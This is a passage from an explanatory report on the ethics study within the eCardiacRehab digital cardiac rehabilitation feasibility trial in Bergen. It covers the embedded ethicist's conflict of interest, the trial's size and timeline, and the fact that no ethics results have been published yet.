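Because she works inside the project, she can raise problems while the developers can still fix them easily, but she is also assessing a programme whose success she has a stake in. Helse Bergen's *What Is Right and Wrong in Digital Home Monitoring?* (2024) presented eCardiacRehab as an example of ethically responsible home monitoring while the programme was still being developed and tested, when it was too early to know whether it was.

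The trial is small, with a planned enrolment of 80, according to Haukeland University Hospital's trial registration, *Electronic Cardiac Rehabilitation (eCardiacRehab) Feasibility Study*. The registration lists ethics among the subjects of study, along with cost-benefit analysis and patients' ability to use digital health services. The researchers began recruiting patients for the 12-week digital programme in July 2025, and most had completed it by the end of the year, according to Helse Bergen's *Season greetings 2025* (2025). Bergsjø was still leading the ethics work in autumn 2025.

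The project presented its feasibility study, *Digital cardiac rehabilitation* (2026), at a session of the European Society of Cardiology's congress on 31 August 2026. No separate results from the ethics work appear to have been published yet. When they are, patients who declined the programme or dropped out may give the most informative answers, since those who finished 12 weeks are the least likely to have found it intrusive.
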